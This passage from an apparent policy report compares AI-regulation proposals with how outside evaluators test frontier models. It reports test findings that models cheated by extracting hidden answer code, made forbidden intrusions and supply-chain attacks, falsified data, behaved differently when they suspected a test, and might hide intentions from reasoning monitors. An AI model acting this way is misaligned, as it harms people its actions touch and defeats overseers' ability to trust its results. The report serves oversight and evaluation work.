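| US drug-trial rule (in force) | First use in people | Before, with a 30-day wait | FDA | Not applicable | Hold on the trial |
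| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | Release | Report due around release; Commission can intervene afterwards | AI Office, plus outside evaluators under the Code | Partly | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Release and extensive internal use | Report before or at release; internal-risk summary every three months | No compulsory outside reviewer | Yes, through the developer's own assessments | $1 million per violation |
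| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 texts) | None directly | No duty before a decision | Private certifiers; enrolled auditors | No specific duty | Certified developers gain a legal defence |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Release | Report before or at release | No compulsory outside reviewer | Yes, through the developer's own assessments | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Release and compliance with the framework | Report before release; audit once a year | Independent auditor | Yes, through the framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
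| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training, internal use and release | Review at least every six months; emergency orders at any time | Licensed verifier and Commerce Department | Yes | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Training and release | Continuing checks | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No separate provision | None |

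### The FRONTIER Act would give Washington a stop button

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", or verifier.

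Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The assessment would cover internal use as well as release.

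Suppose a verifier finds weak monitoring and delivers its report on 1 March. The developer and the Commerce Department would receive it on the same day, so the developer couldn't soften it first. By 15 March the developer would have to tell the verifier how it planned to fix the problem. The verifier would have another week to judge whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the department, and publish a redacted version of the original report. The developer could keep using the model throughout.

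The Commerce Department would be able to order an extra assessment at any time, for example if it heard that a powerful model was about to enter internal use. But the developer wouldn't have to wait for the result, and only an emergency order could make it stop.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend training, internal use or release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

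That reverses the burden in the drug rule. The FDA can block a trial because it doesn't know enough, whereas the commerce secretary would need to show that a catastrophe was present or impending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. For example, a company would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary couldn't suspend the model unless the danger met the much higher threshold for an emergency order.

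Under the bill, a large developer could not train, release or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did. The statement would cover matters such as the company's name, address and owners. Nobody would examine a model's safety before accepting the statement.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and the House referred it to committees the same day. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause targets.

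On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a *Politico* report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, the slow danger that Anthropic's policy describes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

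### Other bills would go further, or less far

A few proposals would block a system's release until the government has tested or approved it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require government testing of the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require every AI company to hold a charter and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. The plan is a framework with no accompanying bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

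The Ban Superintelligence Act would require approval earlier, before companies work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would need a permit from a new federal department, which would define "advanced." Officials would have complete access to the companies' computers and buildings, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the act.

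The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents in structured testing. The shutdown power might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, because the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

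Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in making them hard to use against developers. The draft may still be better than current federal law, which has no equivalent procedure.

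Congress could act on some of this in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump could still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

### Voluntary promises to the White House

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before public release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. The government can review a participating developer's decision to release a model, but cannot block it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House shortened the period after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

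The government didn't publish the framework that explains how these reviews work. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what officials ask for or what they do if they find a problem.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. The companies promised to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and have a board committee review the results and make sure managers fix any problems.

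The Accord promises to monitor training, so it covers more than a law that applies only to release. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the government doesn't decide whether a model may proceed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal way to enforce it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the agreement and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so it could profit from stricter rules on who may perform them.

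Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Nobody can know whether these auditors will affect a training run or a release until they have done some work.

### Should developers need permission?

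The best reason to require permission is that developers can't reverse some decisions. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, anyone can copy them. A European order to withdraw the model won't delete those copies, and a fine won't undo the damage from a catastrophe.

Requiring approval before launch also forces the developer to provide evidence while it still needs the regulator's permission. Otherwise, officials have to build a case against a model already in use, when customers may depend on it and the company can warn that a suspension would disrupt hospitals or banks. A regulator may find it easier to ask for two more weeks of tests before launch than to shut down a popular service.

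Critics reply that the regulator may not know enough to decide. A drug trial has a written plan, a stated dose and a long scientific tradition behind it. A frontier model can do thousands of things, some of which nobody can yet test reliably. If officials applied the FDA's rule about insufficient information strictly, they might have to hold every frontier model, but if they applied it loosely, they could officially approve an unsafe one.

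Supporters of licensed verifiers answer that the government could use private experts, who can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Capitol Releases quotes one supporter of the FRONTIER Act who prefers audits and disclosure to "micromanaging model development". Private verifiers would reduce the government's workload, but officials would still need considerable expertise to choose them. Under that bill, officials would have to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate before licensing the verifier, and revoke the licence if its methods became obsolete. They would also still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh a risk that nobody can measure well.

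Another objection is delay. A month's wait postpones useful products, and a company might have to wait again each time it improved a model. A badly written rule could hold up a security fix. Critics also fear that foreign competitors would keep working during the wait. Trump had postponed signing the June order because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

The drug rule limits the delay by giving the regulator a fixed period, after which the company can proceed if it has heard nothing. An AI law could do the same, and could also exempt safety fixes and let the waiting period overlap with the developer's own tests. Thirty days would give outside evaluators far more time than the four business days SecureBio had with Astra. A waiting period would work better for a release than for training, where it is hard to decide which jobs should restart it.

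The third objection is that licensing would protect the largest companies. Google can afford a department to handle applications, but a start-up may not be able to. An established company could also keep selling its approved model while a rival waited for permission. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against competitors.

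Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its spending and revenue tiers, but these exemptions can also leave out large laboratories with little revenue. Each of the Act's two upper tiers has a revenue test as well as a spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would fall outside both. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it wouldn't need an audit or a verifier. But a company without customers might use its most dangerous models entirely in-house, where outside review is already weakest. A test based on computing power or spending alone would cover such a laboratory and still exempt most start-ups.

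The objection about expertise is the hardest to answer, because it would remain even if the waiting period were short and small companies were exempt. It is weaker against a rule that only requires earlier disclosure. For example, a state could require developers to file their existing risk reports 30 days before release, without letting officials block the release. Regulators and outside experts could then object while the company still had time to change its plans. To cover internal deployment, the reports would have to be due before the company's own staff started using the model.

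## Testing by outsiders before a model is released

US and EU law doesn't require developers to wait for an outsider's approval, so testing before release depends on agreements between developers and evaluators. The developer gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model, often for only a few days, and decides for itself what to do about the results.

### Four days with Astra

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is a good example because SecureBio published its terms. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

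OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave SecureBio several versions of the model. One was a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous biology requests. Evaluators use this kind of version to measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Other versions had safeguards, so SecureBio could also check what an ordinary user could extract.

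SecureBio gave Astra biology questions and longer tasks, such as reproducing AI tools from published papers. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a third test and worse on a fourth. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, about 5 percent compared with 1 percent for Sol.

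These results fill a few paragraphs of the system card. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a longer, confidential report on safeguards, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can't tell how much SecureBio's results influenced that decision. The card's passages on SecureBio include scores but no resulting fixes.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can lead to rounds of testing and fixing before a developer decides whether to release a model. Four days leave little time for a second round.

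### The government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test unreleased models. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary, and neither body can use its test results to block a release.

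The institutes can test rival companies' models in the same way, which no developer can easily do with a competitor's unreleased model. They can also call on experts elsewhere in government. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, helped review the design of one of AISI's simulated networks.

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was an early test of how useful outside review could be. Anthropic had described the model as strikingly good at computer security and at first offered it only to a limited group of industry partners, which a sceptic might have taken for marketing.

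AISI published its own results the following week. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

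These results supported Anthropic's description of the model, but they don't show that AISI influenced the decision to limit its release. Anthropic announced the restriction before AISI published anything. AISI may have shared its findings privately before then, but the published results don't show whether it did.

The test became more useful once officials could compare models from two companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and its average pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks was 71.4 percent, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.5's two successes and Mythos Preview's three means little. But officials could see that a second company had reached roughly the same level, so one developer's caution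 would no longer keep this ability off the market.

### When the model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) had access to the final model, to a version without the usual refusals, and to the model's raw reasoning.

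Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate varied enormously depending on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
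|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If METR drops the attempt, it loses all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

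It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks because the company under review supplied some of the most important evidence.

METR published its summary on 26 June. On the same day, according to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI launched Sol to a group of "trusted partners". Other experts who disagreed with METR's reasoning could object only once those partners had the model. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication.

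### Two opposite findings about Astra

OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within the limits of a task. One OpenAI test gave each model a very hard hacking exercise with a tempting but forbidden system nearby. Sol tried to break into that system in 59.6 percent of runs, while Astra never tried, according to figures that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September.

AISI tested the same tendency in a different setting and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, which insert harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed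 such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

The disagreement is a good argument for outside testing. OpenAI's result was probably accurate for the scenario it chose, but an evaluator who chose another scenario found a serious weakness. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, similarly argues that OpenAI's tests show better behaviour in the settings OpenAI tried but don't show that Astra will respect limits everywhere.

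AISI's result has its own weaknesses. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed that nothing was real, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave on the actual internet. AISI thinks the behaviour could occur outside a simulation, partly because models in earlier incidents mistook real systems for fake ones. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

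### What OpenAI knew at launch

AISI published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI had the main findings by 3 September, when it published a system card with a section on them. That section reports malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12 percent rate is well below the 29.2 percent AISI published later. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

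The card's section on AISI's test doesn't compare Astra with Sol, the model it replaced. A customer who read it at launch would have learned that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets, but not that AISI found it did so more often than Sol. It isn't clear whether AISI had finished that comparison by then.

OpenAI released Astra with a new system that reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause a conversation if the model seems to be acting outside the user's instructions. This is a relevant defence against what AISI found, although OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the system steps in. But OpenAI says the system came from its experience of using Astra internally, where it already had similar monitoring. The timing therefore shows that OpenAI knew about the problem and released the model with a safeguard against it, but not that AISI's test led OpenAI to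 add the safeguard.

### Changes that followed outside tests

The clearest evidence that outside testing changes safeguards comes from OpenAI, which reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws by testing the released version. OpenAI also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes or retrained filters.

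Anthropic described similar work with both institutes in the same month. Government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safety rules for many different requests. Anthropic said it restructured the safeguard instead of merely blocking that method.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a company gains from looking responsive. But they name specific faults and repairs, which makes them much better evidence than a general statement that outside feedback was valuable. The British government's figures are also consistent with them. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Some of that improvement may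 be due to AISI's reports and some to the companies' own work. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Outsiders have also changed how a developer tests. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's danger tests for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and described what OpenAI did in response. Advice on test design could be especially valuable for a release that the developer can't reverse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test methods help most early, while the developer can still change the design.

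GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example of outsiders affecting the scope of access, because the government clearly influenced who could use the model and when. OpenAI limited the first release under what it called a "government access process", which it described as a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. It objected to making this the normal procedure because it said this would keep the best tools from users, companies and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI did not say that a particular test result had led to the restriction, so the case is better evidence of political influence than of test results changing a developer's decision.

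Unsurprisingly, cases in which an outside evaluator's finding changed a release date are harder to document. A company may be able to repair a filter in a day without disappointing anyone, but if the evaluator finds a bad tendency in the model itself, as AISI did with Astra, the remedy may be more training, which could take weeks and might not work.

### Shortened testing

Other evaluators, like SecureBio, had little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and had fast access and a view of the model's reasoning for only two of them. AISI, which also examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, had to leave out its tests on long tasks and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the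 problem to get worse.

Testing time matters more as models get better at long tasks. When AISI had GPT-6 Astra attack a more heavily defended network, the median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator with four days could run many copies in parallel, but would have little time to study the results, fix a fault in the test and run it again.

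In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that Astra was well behaved, because the testing period was short and, at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation.

Testing periods are short for some defensible reasons. Evaluators want a version close to the final one, which exists only shortly before release, and every extra week delays a product that the company believes is ready. Giving outsiders access to a dangerous model also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. AISI reported that AI agents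 had acted without authorisation during one of its own cyber exercises, and it later changed its security arrangements.

None of this explains why a company would agree to give evaluators five days and then provide four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the problem is bargaining power. He said companies can almost dictate terms, and only a legal requirement would change that. A developer could also ease the problem by giving evaluators an early version of the model for most of their tests and the final version for a short recheck.

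### The tested model and the released one

Even a near-final model can differ from the released product in important ways, because the company may train it further, add filters, or connect it to new tools. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that supplying outsiders with a near-identical version and full records of the original tests is often difficult.

Some differences between the tested model and the released one are deliberate and make the released product safer. In its most recent tests, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the heavily defended network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter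 safeguards. AISI's finding and OpenAI's reply can both be true, because AISI measured what the model can do if the safeguards fail, while customers use it with the safeguards on.

The exercise was also easier in some respects than an attack on a real company, because AISI's network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had hoped to use the network for several months, but the models beat it as soon as AISI tried them. An evaluator whose test has been beaten needs to build a harder one before it can measure whether the next model is more capable.

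Other differences could make the released product less safe than the tests suggest. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long hacking tasks. AISI warned that if this persisted after release, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. An outsider can report such a fault before launch but has to test the released product to find out whether the developer fixed it.

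### What happens before the test

OpenAI made the most consequential judgement about Astra before release, largely on its own evidence. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the rollout, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, a large increase over Sol's 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one, in a test where Astra worked for up to 12 hours against a hardened operating system. Irregular's findings alone would have given OpenAI a weaker case for the Critical designation and the stricter safeguards that come with it.

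By then, OpenAI's staff had been using Astra for some time. OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use, but the company ran these checks itself.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. Its work on Sol also led it to doubt what these tests can show. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents in which Sol cheated or hid its misbehaviour, since a company that catches these might also catch something worse. But if a later model seems to misbehave less, it may be better behaved or merely better at avoiding detection. METR thinks an evaluator cannot find out which from an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

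## Outside review of a developer's written risk assessment

An outsider who reviews a developer's written risk report can ask about things that a test of the finished model won't reveal, such as how the company trained the model and how its staff use it. The developer writes its argument that the risk is acceptable. The reviewer then reads a fuller version than the public will get, questions the staff responsible, and publishes an opinion on where the argument holds and where it fails. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way since 2025.

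### How a review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would take harmful actions on its own and help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting a hidden flaw in code or tampering with its successor's training data. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out such a plan, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting one, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

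On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft that included the passages it planned to redact. The reviewers could question staff in a shared Slack channel. They also received a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the reviewers needed to rely on but could not easily verify. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR asked the company to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Such interviews are a sensible way to catch a false statement, but METR had conducted only one by the time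 it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

METR rated the main claims on the information behind them, the quality of the reasoning, and whether it agreed with them. It found no "critical" problems, which it defined as those that would probably change the report's conclusion. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

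### What developers have promised

Anthropic's policy sets a timetable for the outside reviews the company commissions but commits less firmly to holding them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 only committed the company to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report when Mowshowitz wrote his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR examined the report anyway because Anthropic had invited it to look at the company's research.

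Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a related pilot, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies would operate outside their developers' control. Taking part in a pilot doesn't oblige a company to accept another review. Firmer duties come from the European Code's request for independent testing and the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

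### A question that changed the report

The 2025 pilot could not affect the release of Opus 4 or 4.1 because Anthropic had already deployed both models when it wrote the report. Anthropic described the pilot as practice for duties it might later have under its policy. METR's questions still changed what Anthropic knew about its own models.

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and then revised parts of the report.

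METR also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the reasoning of later models, and was encouraged that the company suggested steps in that direction. This is good evidence that a developer can learn from a reviewer, and the proposal may have affected future training.

Anthropic fixed other problems too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave almost by instinct, without writing down a plan, and might recognise tests without mentioning it. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable.

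### Agreement that depended on later evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It was again concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour too.

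METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had this evidence.

Anthropic responded with a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision and recommended that readers use its review of the original. This is good practice because a reader who sees only the corrected report can't tell what the developer would have published without the review.

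METR was more critical of a section on automated research in Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do the whole job.

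METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, but by then the model had been on sale for months.

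### The factor-of-two threshold

The main dispute about Anthropic's August report was over the possibility it had overlooked in February. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains it as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

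"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. If each model arrives sooner than the last, staff have less time to check it before it starts work on its successor. A factor of two is an early warning because people still direct the research at that stage and the company has time to strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

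The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa adds that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

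Brinsa's account is second-hand, so its exact wording deserves some caution. But METR, which had read both versions, reached a similar verdict. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to an Associated Press story that KSL published as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

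Both versions may have reflected Anthropic's honest best guess, but the public one left out how close the company thought it might be to a threshold that would require stronger safeguards. A reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that the threshold was still some way off.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its results on 5 November. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff. It studied the data and did not ask to use the unreleased models. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project was separate from the company's arrangement for embedded evaluators.

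METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19 a year, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. For unreleased models, METR used dates such as the day most Anthropic employees got access.

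Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's result as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who could see only public models would therefore have underestimated the change.

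The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa notes that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

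| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
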